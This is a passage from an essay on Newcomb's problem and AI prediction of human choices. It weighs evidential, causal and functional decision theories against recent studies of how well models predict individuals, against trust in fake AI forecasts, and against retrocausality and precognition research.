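Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or two, and you expect the extra data to move the predictor's estimate to either 0.6 or 0.4. Then v is 0.01 and s is 0.04, so one-boxing gains an expected $40,000 from the opaque box and costs $1,000. If you expect the extra data to move the estimate only to 0.51 or 0.49, s is 0.0004, the gain is $400, and you should take both boxes. If the predictor has no data that you lack, v is zero and you should take both boxes whatever the prizes are. Hoang proves that giving the predictor more data never lowers v. He compares expected rewards given each choice, as EDT does, though he calls the comparison counterfactual, so a follower of CDT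 has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Hoang assumes that the predictor has all of the chooser's data, but a future AI probably wouldn't. It might know how ten million similar people have behaved, but not what the chooser was thinking this morning. Hoang expects the same broad pattern when each side knows things that the other doesn't, but he leaves the proof to others.

### What AI systems can predict now

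Groups are easier to predict than individuals because many personal quirks cancel out. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, a small model built from established principles of memory and learning and trained on seven million choices from 137 psychology experiments. In simulated experiments, CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original researchers had reported. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. In 15 social science studies outside its training data, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 90.5 percent of the effects.

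Newcomb's predictor needs a different skill. Knowing that 40 percent of people take one box doesn't help it decide whose box to fill.

Researchers have tried to predict individuals in two main ways. One is to train a model on many people's behaviour and test it on other people. Chiron and Centaur are examples. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, which was built from Meta's language model Llama. The other way is to build a "digital twin" of one person by giving a language model a long interview with that person, or hundreds of their survey answers, and asking it to answer new questions as they would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives results for twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports on twins built from a large survey called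 Twin-2K-500. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins given a person's full record with twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex.

| Model | People and task | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (Binz and colleagues) | Next choice in an experiment, given the person's earlier ones; 60,092 people, a tenth of them kept for testing | 57% for specialised psychological models | 64% |
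| Chiron (Ye and colleagues) | 30,773 withheld answers and choices in 29 domains | 39–42% for leading general-purpose language models | 50% |
| Interview twins (*Synthetic Personalities*) | Answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll | 74% for demographic facts alone | 83%, or 86% with survey answers added |
| Twin-2K-500 (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*) | Further answers from 2,058 Americans who had each given more than 500 | About 82% for people repeating their own answers | 72% |
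| Full-record twins (*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*) | Closeness to the person's own responses | 63% for random answers, 74.6% for demographic facts alone | 74.8% |

These scores measure different things. Centaur's is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the choices people made. Chiron's is the percentage of answers it predicted correctly, but many of its questions have more than two possible answers, so random guessing would score below 50 percent. The interview twins' scores are their accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 percent of her answers and her twin gets 68 percent right, the twin scores 85 percent. The score in the last row includes partial credit for near misses.

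The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that an AI with a detailed record of a person can already predict that person well. Adding the full record to demographic facts raised the score by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The full record did improve the twins' predictions of who would give higher or lower answers than other people, though the correlation remained modest. The interview twins gained more from the extra material, but their score fell to 66 percent on economic games, which resemble Newcomb's problem more than an opinion poll does.

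A predictor that relies on demographic facts is also the easiest kind to anticipate if you know how people like you tend to choose, because Hoang's v is then close to zero. But most people don't know how others like them choose in Newcomb's problem, so according to EDT, even a prediction based on a stereotype could give them some reason to leave the thousand.

The low scores of general-purpose models are a poor guide to how well an AI could do if it were trained to predict people's choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants, to compare language models with people. It reports that the training that follows a model's initial training on text makes the model behave less like a human. Chiron's lead over much better-known systems also suggests that training on the right data matters a lot.

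None of the tests in the table involved predicting choices in Newcomb's problem. But together with the rule that Shafir and Tversky found, they make it likely that a system built today could predict those choices with more than 0.5005 accuracy, and unlikely that it could come near 0.99 for a stranger.

### Is there a ceiling?

Some of the remaining error may come from people's inconsistency rather than from the models. If people reproduce only 82 percent of their own answers, it would be surprising for a twin to do much better. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, looked for a ceiling on accuracy by training fourteen language models of different sizes on Centaur's training data. With new people in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Models with around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match Centaur, which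 has 70 billion, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. But on eighteen unfamiliar experiments the larger models were clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling.

Other kinds of model may not have the same limit, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that their training method may be what limits theirs. CORE's results give some support to this. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters, and it beat a conventional model of similar design and training in all 62. It did worst at reproducing effects in language and social judgment, which Binz and Schulz attribute to its having learned nothing about the world outside the laboratory. Someone deciding how to deal with a powerful AI would draw on that kind of knowledge.

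The consistency of people's own answers isn't a firm limit on prediction accuracy either. Someone who answers differently two weeks later may have been tired the first time or have read something in between. A predictor with this information could predict the person's later answers more accurately than the earlier answers would.

### Accidents and surroundings

Neal suggests that a person's choice might depend on accidents, such as whether a particular memory comes back to her while she is deliberating or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. No list of her traits would reveal either. He thinks an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts, if that is possible at all.

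This limit would affect some people much more than others. A person who has defended two-boxing for twenty years is unlikely to change her mind because of something as minor as a broken pencil. A more intelligent predictor could work out who has settled views and what those views are, but extra intelligence would soon stop helping it predict people who are undecided.

To simulate someone's deliberations, a predictor would also have to know her surroundings. Neal therefore seals his chooser in a room whose contents the predictor knows. Real people take phone calls, argue with friends and read the news. The longer the gap between the forecast and the choice, the more of these events the AI has to foresee. Intelligence would help a little, since some of what happens to people is routine, but surveillance would help much more. If the AI could also talk to her in the meantime, it might use persuasion,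 a different skill from prediction, to make its forecast come true.

### Choosing at random

In Neal's example, some people one-box with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, so even a predictor that always knows which group someone belongs to is right only 80 percent of the time. A more intelligent predictor can't do better if people use a good physical source of randomness, but it could if they only think they are choosing at random. For example, someone might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know what she will do until she has done the sum, but anybody with her number can do it too.

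Under Nozick's rule, the predictor withholds the million from people who randomise. Neal considers this arbitrary, and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. But the rule closes a loophole. Suppose a predictor fills the box whenever it expects someone to one-box with a probability above one half. If it foresees that a person will one-box with probability 0.51, that person always gets the million and also gets the extra thousand 49% of the time.

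A predictor could discourage randomising more gently. Neal cites a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the predictor puts the million in the box with the same probability that the chooser will one-box. EDT then recommends one-boxing with probability 1, and CDT recommends two-boxing with probability 1. So although randomising limits how accurate an AI can be, the AI can arrange its offer so that people have little reason to randomise.

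### Setting out to defy the forecast

Some people might want to prove the predictor wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes human behaviour unpredictable in principle. Suppose a woman wants only to do the opposite of what someone has predicted, and she has the predictor's data and theories and as much computing power. She can work out the prediction and do the other thing. She can also use any improvement in the predictor's methods.

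David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument needs both the predictor and the defier to finish their calculations. The predictor must follow the defier's reasoning to the end, and that reasoning includes working out what the predictor will conclude. For any given defier there might be a predictor with enough time to finish, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough time when they face each other.

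Scriven's contest between equals would not arise with a superintelligence, because a human could not repeat its calculations to work out the forecast and then defy it. She might still resolve to be contrary, but the AI could take that into account. Greater intelligence therefore removes this limit on prediction almost entirely, provided the forecast stays secret.

Intelligence doesn't help the predictor if the person choosing can see the forecast. Neal considers the version in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who takes both boxes when she sees the million, and only the empty box when she doesn't, will falsify any forecast the predictor makes. Someone with the opposite policy will confirm any forecast. In both cases the forecast influences the choice, which doesn't happen in the standard problem.

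An AI could also defy a person's predictions about her own choice. Hoang imagines a row of boxes and a predictor that knows how likely the chooser thinks she is to take each one. The predictor puts the prize in a box she thinks she is unlikely to take. With ten boxes, she must expect to choose wrongly with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever method she uses to decide.

### People who survive only as records

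A later AI might have to predict the choices of people it can no longer question or observe, so its accuracy would depend on the records they left. Suppose 70 percent of the people who would leave a particular record would take one box. A predictor that has only that record can't expect to be right about them more than 70 percent of the time. A superintelligence could not recover thoughts that had left no trace, but it would get much closer to this limit than current systems do, because it could compare a person with everyone else who left a record and notice patterns in the person's writing that nobody today would recognise.

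Current systems appear to be far from the limit. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes tests in which language models read people's writing and then filled in personality questionnaires on their behalf. Most of the answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own default assumptions. The clearest exception was GPT-4, now a fairly old model, and it succeeded only on some traits. Chiron estimates personality and mood from people's writing slightly better than leading general-purpose models do, but its estimates have an average correlation of only 0.39 with how people describe themselves, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between people.

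There is much less evidence about the mixed records that a later AI would probably find. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, published research in mid-2026 still lacked twins built from the kinds of files that companies already hold on their customers. In most of the other tests, people had answered hundreds of questions or given an interview so that researchers could model them, and few people have left records as convenient as those.

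### Believing in a predictor that isn't there

People may treat an AI as a good predictor before it is one. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the basic task, one box always held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already forecast their choice and that the $3 was there only if it had forecast one-boxing. They didn't say how accurate the AI was. In fact, the AI made no forecasts, and the researchers fixed its "predictions" in advance.

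In the first study, 200 people saw either a cartoon robot whose eyes followed their cursor or a spinning wheel that supposedly filled the box at random. Of those who saw the robot, 41 percent took one box, compared with 26 percent of those who saw the wheel. In the second study, which had 601 participants, the one-boxing rate was 45 percent for an AI that participants never interacted with and 15.3 percent for a random generator. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then told them it knew what they would do. Of these, 42 percent took one box, so the conversation made no difference. Across the two studies, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device.

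Each one-boxer gave up $1 by not taking both boxes. Taking both would have earned them $4 if the AI always predicted one-boxing and $1 if it always predicted two-boxing. Naito and Shirado calculate that the average loss was between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of what people would have earned by taking both boxes.

Giving up the dollar can be reasonable for someone who treats her choice as evidence of the forecast. With these payoffs, however, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the AI's accuracy is above two-thirds, and participants in the second study guessed on average that it would be right about 62 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. Some participants may have believed the AI was much more accurate, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Many one-boxers therefore seem to have made a choice that their own beliefs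 about the AI didn't justify, even under EDT. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain this, since people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were more likely to one-box. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to one-box, while beliefs about free will made no difference.

The third study used stories. In one, a company has already made its final decision about hiring you, and it makes an offer only if its AI predicted that you would not go to interviews elsewhere. Another equally attractive company then invites you to an interview. Turning down the interview corresponds to one-boxing. The other stories involved a mobile data coupon and a freelancing website. The 303 participants made the one-box choice in 10.6 percent of cases when the story contained no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had. So the effect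 was not specific to AI, and it was somewhat larger with human experts.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one whether the AI had predicted correctly. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing declined in the second group, but 30.6 percent still took one box in the last round, twice the share who did so with the random generator in the second study. Naito and Shirado describe this as persisting after five failed predictions in a row, which slightly overstates it. People making their fifth choice had seen the results of only four rounds, and the AI had failed only in the rounds where they one-boxed. Still, those who had one-boxed every time had seen four wrong predictions and won nothing.

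The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last, although its predictions never changed. The improvement came from people in the second group, who learned to take both boxes, as the AI predicted they would. By the last round, the AI that always predicted two-boxing was right about 69 percent of the people it faced, even though it could not tell them apart.

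## What a choice can depend on without influence backward in time

An AI that predicts your choice fills the box or leaves it empty before you choose, so many people think one-boxers are trying to change the past. They object that nobody has ever verified that the future can influence the past. If it can't, nothing you do today can alter what a predictor did yesterday, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't do anything to you now.

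They are right that nobody has found such a channel. But most one-boxers never relied on one.

### Physics and precognition

In some readings of quantum mechanics, a physicist's choice of what to measure influences the state a particle was in before the measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019), Olivier Costa de Beauregard suggested this in 1947 to his supervisor, Louis de Broglie, who forbade him to publish it until 1953. The idea could explain why measurements on two distant particles are more strongly correlated than ordinary causes seem to allow. The proof that ordinary causes can't produce these correlations assumes that a particle's state doesn't depend on which measurement somebody makes later. Without that assumption, an influence could run back from one measurement to the time when the particles were together,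 then forward to the other measurement.

None of this would let anyone send a message to the past, because the earlier state is hidden and any attempt to read it would disturb it. The physicists Wood and Spekkens argued in 2015 that a causal influence would have to be suspiciously well tuned never to show up as a usable correlation. Even if the influence is real, it doesn't help a predictor, which has to read something before it fills the box.

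General relativity allows a different route, called a closed timelike curve. A traveller on this path through space and time always moves into her own next moment, yet eventually arrives back at the event she started from. Physicists have studied whether an advanced civilisation could produce such paths, for example with wormholes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Machines* (2004), no conclusive proof rules it out. However, the machines they discuss can't take anyone back to a time before the machine operated. If an AI switched on the first one in 2060, it could not use it to reach a box opened in 2026. Physicists of the 1960s and 1970s also discussed tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. Nobody has found any, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, they might carry messages to the past if they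 exist and can carry signals.

Some philosophers think influence on the past is incoherent, whatever physics allows. Their "bilking argument" is that if a later event is said to bring about an earlier one, you can wait until the earlier event has happened and then prevent the later one. Michael Dummett replied in 1964 that the argument works only if you can find out about the earlier event independently of any intention to bring it about. In Newcomb's problem you can't, because the box is opaque, so the argument doesn't refute someone who insists that one-boxing makes the million appear. It does apply when both boxes are transparent, because you can then see the million and take both boxes.

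The best-known experimental evidence for influence from the future came from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who published nine experiments on precognition in 2011. In one, people guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, and a computer chose the side at random only after they had guessed. They were right 53.1 percent of the time when the picture was erotic. In Newcomb's problem, a precognitive predictor with an accuracy of 0.531 would have a sensitivity of 0.062, so one-boxing would add $62,000 on average from the opaque box while giving up $1,000. Even a follower of CDT would take one box, because the choice would be causing the forecast.

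The effect did not replicate. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, tried three times to repeat another of Bem's experiments, in which an exercise done after a memory test supposedly improved people's scores on it. They tested 150 people and found no effect. Supporters pointed to the combined evidence, and Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. But pooling doesn't remove the flaws of the original studies. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the curtain experiment using a protocol that a panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents had agreed on, and sent each result straight to a public archive. Participants guessed correctly 49.89 percent of the time.

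Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) report the largest replication attempt so far in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*. They ran three studies with 26,483 participants. The first didn't reproduce Bem's effect but suggested that people did slightly worse than chance. The second tested this with 127,000 guesses and seemed to confirm it, with 49.65 percent correct. The third used 217,800 guesses and got 50.07 percent correct, which is consistent with chance. Walleczek and his colleagues think the second result was probably a false positive or some other product of the method.

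Even 217,800 guesses can't rule out an accuracy of 50.05 percent, the level above which one-boxing pays more on average with the usual prizes. The case against precognition therefore rests partly on there being no known way for it to work.

### Nozick's exclusion and the dissenters

One-boxers don't need influence backward in time to be possible. Neal points out that Nozick explicitly set it aside in his original paper, and Neal's own conditions require a predictor that is part of the physical world and can't see the future. If the choice could cause the forecast, CDT and EDT would both recommend one-boxing, so there would be no puzzle.

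A few writers have argued for backward causation in Newcomb's problem. Schmidt argued in 1998 that a version with a highly accurate predictor is best understood as a case of it. Neal replies that nothing in Schmidt's story involves backward causation in the ordinary sense. Schmidt also gives the chooser only a minute to decide. Neal remarks that if the argument needs this limit, the paper refutes itself, because it must have taken longer than a minute to write.

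In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss a time-travel case that Nikk Effingham takes from Daniel Nolan. You travel back to an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find, and you badly want a certain statue. A newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find it. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Should you cut off a thumb?

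Effingham thinks you should, if you value the statue more than the thumb, and that even a follower of CDT should agree. He starts with a healthy, determined man who plans to travel to 1930 with a gun and kill his own grandfather. You would be foolish to bet on his success, however good his aim, because you know the grandfather survived. So when you ask what would happen if the man tried, you should assume that the grandfather would still survive and that something else would change, such as the gun jamming. Effingham applies the same rule to an enemy whom you could trick into using a time machine. On his view of time travel, the trip is either impossible or wildly improbable, so if you trick the enemy, something will stop the trip, even if the only thing that could is a very unlikely virus. In the sense that matters for choosing, the virus then depends on your trick, though no physical process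 connects the two.

Huw Price concludes more generally that cases of supernatural foreknowledge reveal a fault in CDT itself, and that what an act causes depends partly on what we have reason to believe will happen. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reject both arguments. They hold that someone can consistently keep reasoning as a two-boxer even in these cases. In their view, a two-boxer who loses out looks absurd but hasn't been irrational, like someone who scorns superstition, walks under a ladder and promptly falls over.

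Whoever is right, these cases depend on unusually good information about the future. The newspaper comes from a day when the statue has already turned up. People who wonder what a future AI will do have no comparable information, so they can't treat its behaviour as fixed and reason backward from it.

### Common causes and the smoking lesion

Correlation through a common cause, as in the chewing-gum case, doesn't require influence on the past. The standard example is the smoking lesion. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a certain lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, says she clearly should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

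Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models the case with four equations, which determine whether a person has the lesion, whether she smokes given whether she has it, whether she gets cancer, and how well off she ends up. Each equation has a term for everything else that makes people differ. EDT uses E(U | A = smoke), the average welfare of the people who in fact smoke. To apply CDT, you delete the equation for smoking, make everyone smoke, and work out the new average, E(U(smoke)). The equation for the lesion doesn't include smoking, so making everyone smoke doesn't change who has the lesion.

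An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these averages can be. Suppose 20 percent of people have the lesion. Of those with it, 80 percent smoke and 90 percent get cancer. Of the rest, 20 percent smoke and 5 percent get cancer. Smoking has no effect on cancer. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 point, and cancer is a loss of 100.

| | Chance of cancer under EDT | Value under EDT | Chance of cancer under CDT | Value under CDT |
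|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan smokes | 47.5% | −46.5 | 22% | −21 |
| Susan doesn't smoke | 10% | −10 | 22% | −22 |

On a simple application of EDT, Susan should give up smoking, though it is a harmless pleasure, because smokers tend to have the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply by pointing to her craving, as they did in the gum case, an argument known as the "tickle defence". Suppose the lesion works by making people want to smoke, and that Susan, given her craving, has a 50 percent chance of having it. Whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 47.5 percent either way, and EDT recommends smoking. Ahmed adds that if Susan can feel such a craving, her case can't help anyone choose between the two theories.

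Neal finds the defence too clever. He suspects that people first think about causes and see that Susan should smoke, and that defenders of EDT then look for a way to reach the same answer without mentioning causes.

Neal also describes a version in which there is no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is harmless and that smokers get more cancer. The lesion influences which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason like followers of CDT, so they smoke, while people without it tend to abstain. Susan can't learn whether she has the lesion from her desires, because everyone has the same ones. Her choice itself is evidence of whether she has it, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke.

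Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd. A realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion can't be working through their choice between the theories. Neal answers that this argument doesn't apply if everyone has heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, whether or not they have the lesion. Neal replies that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that thoughtful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades.

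### When everyone gets the same forecast

Neal then tries to extend this conclusion from the lesion case to Newcomb's problem. His intermediate step is an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two. You know that 80 percent of people would make the same choice, but not which choice.

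If you consider yourself typical and start with no idea which choice the majority makes, your own choice is evidence of theirs. Four people in five choose with the majority, so if you one-box, you should be 80 percent confident that the million is there. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as it would with an ordinary predictor that is 80 percent accurate.

Two hypothetical towns have 1,000 people each. In the first, 800 one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and 200 two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. In the second, 200 one-boxers get nothing and 800 two-boxers get $1,000 each. The two-boxers are richer than the one-boxers in both towns, so "Why ain'cha rich?" loses its force as an objection to two-boxing. Each one-boxer expects to be rich only because she takes her own choice as a sign of what everyone else will do.

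Ahmed and Price have argued for EDT on the grounds that one-boxing brings a better average return. It still does if you pool the towns, with one-boxers averaging $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But the argument is much less convincing here than in the standard problem, since most of the one-boxers are rich because of the town they live in, and taking only one box doesn't change which town that is.

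An AI might put people in this position if it used what it knew about people in general to decide how to treat humanity as a whole. One person's choice would then usually be poor evidence of the forecast, even under EDT, because people already know a good deal about how others behave. Someone who has seen how a thousand people chose learns almost nothing about the majority from her own choice.

Neal thinks that forecasts based on categories differ from the lesion case only in being more complicated. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80 percent of the time. It may use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The townspeople differ in religion, relatives, favourite books and much else, and some of these differences affect how they choose, though you can't tell which. Whatever the connection is, you would take both boxes if you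 knew it, so Neal thinks you should take both when you don't. He suggests that people see this more easily in the lesion case because they can picture a single lesion but not thousands of small influences.

### Ahmed's answer, and what it costs

John Pollock gave a similar argument in which the predictor fills the opaque box if you have one variant of a single gene and leaves it empty if you have the other. If you took a genetic test before choosing, you would know what was in the box and would take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

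Ahmed replies that the test gives you a different problem. Your choice is evidence of what is in the box only until the test, because after it you already know. One-boxing can therefore be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Insisting that the answer must be the same both times assumes that only causes matter, which is the point in dispute.

This is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose half of people have each variant and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. If you take the test and then both boxes, you can expect $501,000. If you one-box without the test, your expected winnings under EDT are $900,000. A follower of EDT should therefore refuse a free test, and should be willing to pay up to $399,000 to avoid hearing the result. It is hard to believe that a rational person would pay that much to stay ignorant about a box she is about to open.

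Neal makes a similar point about the lesion that affects decision rules. He thinks a follower of EDT would pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result. With the figures in the table, this is true only if wanting the test is itself a sign of health. Otherwise, a plan to take the test and then smoke leaves her chance of cancer at 22 percent, while abstaining without a test puts it at 10 percent by EDT's reckoning, so she would prefer to abstain, which is also strange.

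Neal's argument for two-boxing applies only to forecasts based on statistics. He reaches a different answer for a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts, because the chooser then can't be sure she isn't the simulation.

### The output of a procedure

Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which a gene causes both an act, such as chewing gum, and a disease. Yudkowsky answers that a follower of CDT who could make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examined her would resolve to take one box, but would have no reason to resolve to give up gum, since that wouldn't remove the gene.

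Yudkowsky offers this as a contrast between two problems, but it also separates two ways of predicting. Resolving to one-box would change what a predictor found if it modelled your reasoning, but would make no difference if it went by your birthplace. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill imagines a predictor that has only noticed that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, so it fails to give the answer its supporters want in many versions of the problem that motivates it. A supporter could accept this and say that such a predictor is another case like the smoking lesion. But a follower of FDT still needs to know how an AI makes its forecasts, as well as how often they are right.

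A diagram with arrows from causes to effects shows how FDT reaches its answers. A follower of CDT would put your character and beliefs at the time of the examination at the top. Arrows run from these to the forecast and to your act, and another runs from the forecast to the contents of the box. The contents and your act each have an arrow to your winnings. To evaluate one-boxing, she erases the arrow into the act, sets the act to "one box", and follows the remaining arrows forward. None leads from the act to the forecast, so the contents of the box don't change.

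FDT adds a point at the top of the diagram for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it faces this problem. One arrow runs from this point to her act, and another runs to the forecast, because the predictor worked out what the procedure would output. An agent who follows FDT sets this point, rather than the act, to "one box". The act and the forecast then both change, and she finds a million dollars. There is still no arrow from the act to the forecast, or from any later event to an earlier one.

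Unlike the others, the new point doesn't stand for an event. Two calculators in different cities both show 56 for 7 × 8 because they are working out the same thing. Neither affects the other, and nothing like the lesion makes them agree. FDT treats your decision as the output of a procedure, which you work out in the room and the predictor worked out earlier. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the procedure's output to the lesion, so a follower of FDT smokes.

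### Supposing that arithmetic came out differently

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he rejects the theory. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which turned it down. One of his main complaints is that nobody has explained how to do the step where you set the procedure's output.

If your procedure actually produces "two boxes", then supposing that it produces "one box" is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. It is unclear what else you should change to make the supposition fit. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions only to show that they lead to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so you could conclude that the box holds a million dollars or that it is empty. It is also unclear what you should keep fixed. For example, your procedure might give one answer in Newcomb's problem and another in a very different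 problem. When you imagine a different answer to the first, may you keep the answer to the second? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in another situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the main open question for their theory. One possible reply is that you don't know what your procedure will output until you finish deliberating, so neither supposition looks false to you at the time, and people often reason sensibly about unfinished calculations. But that kind of uncertainty gives you only the probability of the million given each output, which is the kind of probability EDT already uses. FDT needs something more to explain why the forecast should change with the output while the lesion stays fixed.

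Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition by supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who one-boxes in this situation. Such agents could exist, so you don't have to suppose that any arithmetic is different. He says he doesn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't do this.

MacAskill raises a related difficulty about when two machines are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its users read the minus sign as a plus, it does the same sums as ours. If they read it as we do, it gets nearly everything wrong. The machine is physically the same in both cases, so whether it runs the same procedure as ours seems to depend on how people interpret it. It would be strange if what you ought to do depended on their interpretation.

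A defender can reply that it doesn't matter whether the calculators count as the same, because anyone who knows the rule for the signs can work out one display from the other. That reply works fairly well for calculators, but a forecast about a person is harder. Suppose an AI has learned from millions of people's writing to predict who will one-box, without reproducing the steps of anybody's reasoning. Its forecast might depend a little on the output of your procedure, or not at all, and there is no agreed way to measure how much.

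### Advice that leaves you worse off

Critics also object that FDT sometimes has people do things they know will hurt them. In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people seldom target those who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

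MacAskill's example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who is long dead put the bomb in the left box because she forecast that you would take the right one, and she left you a note saying so. If she had forecast that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

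Supporters of FDT reply that someone who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb there. Even if she values her life at a trillion dollars, this disposition costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average, while someone who would take the right box pays $100 nearly every time. This is a good reason to become a person who takes the left box, if you can do so before the predictor examines you. But a calculation of averages doesn't settle whether it is also a reason to set off a bomb you can see in front of you. Parfit raised the same question with his coconut.

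Yudkowsky and Soares often say that their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), wins more than its rivals. Schwarz replies that this depends on how you measure winning. People who follow FDT do better if you count how rarely they are blackmailed, but worse if you compare only people who are already being blackmailed. Someone could also decide to punish everyone who uses FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by limiting their claim to problems in which the outcome depends only on how the agent acts or would have acted.

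One of Schwarz's examples seems to fall outside that limit. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, even though this will make you miserable. A supporter of FDT can reply that the example doesn't compare theories fairly, since the outcome depends on what your father did. But FDT still gives this advice, and someone who follows it will have a worse life.

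Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs FDT to get its benefits. A follower of CDT will refuse to pay a blackmailer if she is too proud to give in, even at the price of ruin, and will cooperate with her twin if she cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as her own. If he were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. They may become more common for people who deal with AI systems that can predict them.

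Sjölander objects that people on several sides of the debate say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring a decision theory by how well people would do on average if it were enforced across a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best performer is what he calls personal decision theory, in which each person estimates how she herself would fare if she did each act, rather than how people in general would fare.

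In Newcomb's problem, the effect of teaching people to one-box depends on when they are taught. If schools teach everyone to one-box before a predictor that models their reasoning examines them, nearly all of them will leave with a million dollars. If the lessons come after the predictor has filled the boxes, each person who learns to one-box gives up a thousand dollars and gains nothing.

### What survives the objection

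Acting now can't change what has already happened, because influence doesn't travel backward in time. You can't put money into one box by declining to take the other. Nor can a future AI help or harm anyone today. Until somebody builds it, only people's ideas about it can influence them.

A one-boxer can accept all of this and still say that her choice is correlated with an AI's forecast, or that her choice and the forecast depend on the same reasoning. Each claim needs its own evidence. To support the first, she needs reason to think that the forecasts distinguish people who choose differently, even among those who know as much about themselves as she does. The second is harder to support because a good track record isn't enough. A predictor that uses birthplace could be right as often as one that models people's reasoning, but only the one that models reasoning would have made a different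 forecast if her reasoning had led her to a different choice.

People could test an existing AI for this difference by giving it records of two people who are alike except in how they reason about such choices, and seeing whether its forecasts differ. They can't run that test on an AI that nobody has built.

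## Simulation, when a party may itself be the copy

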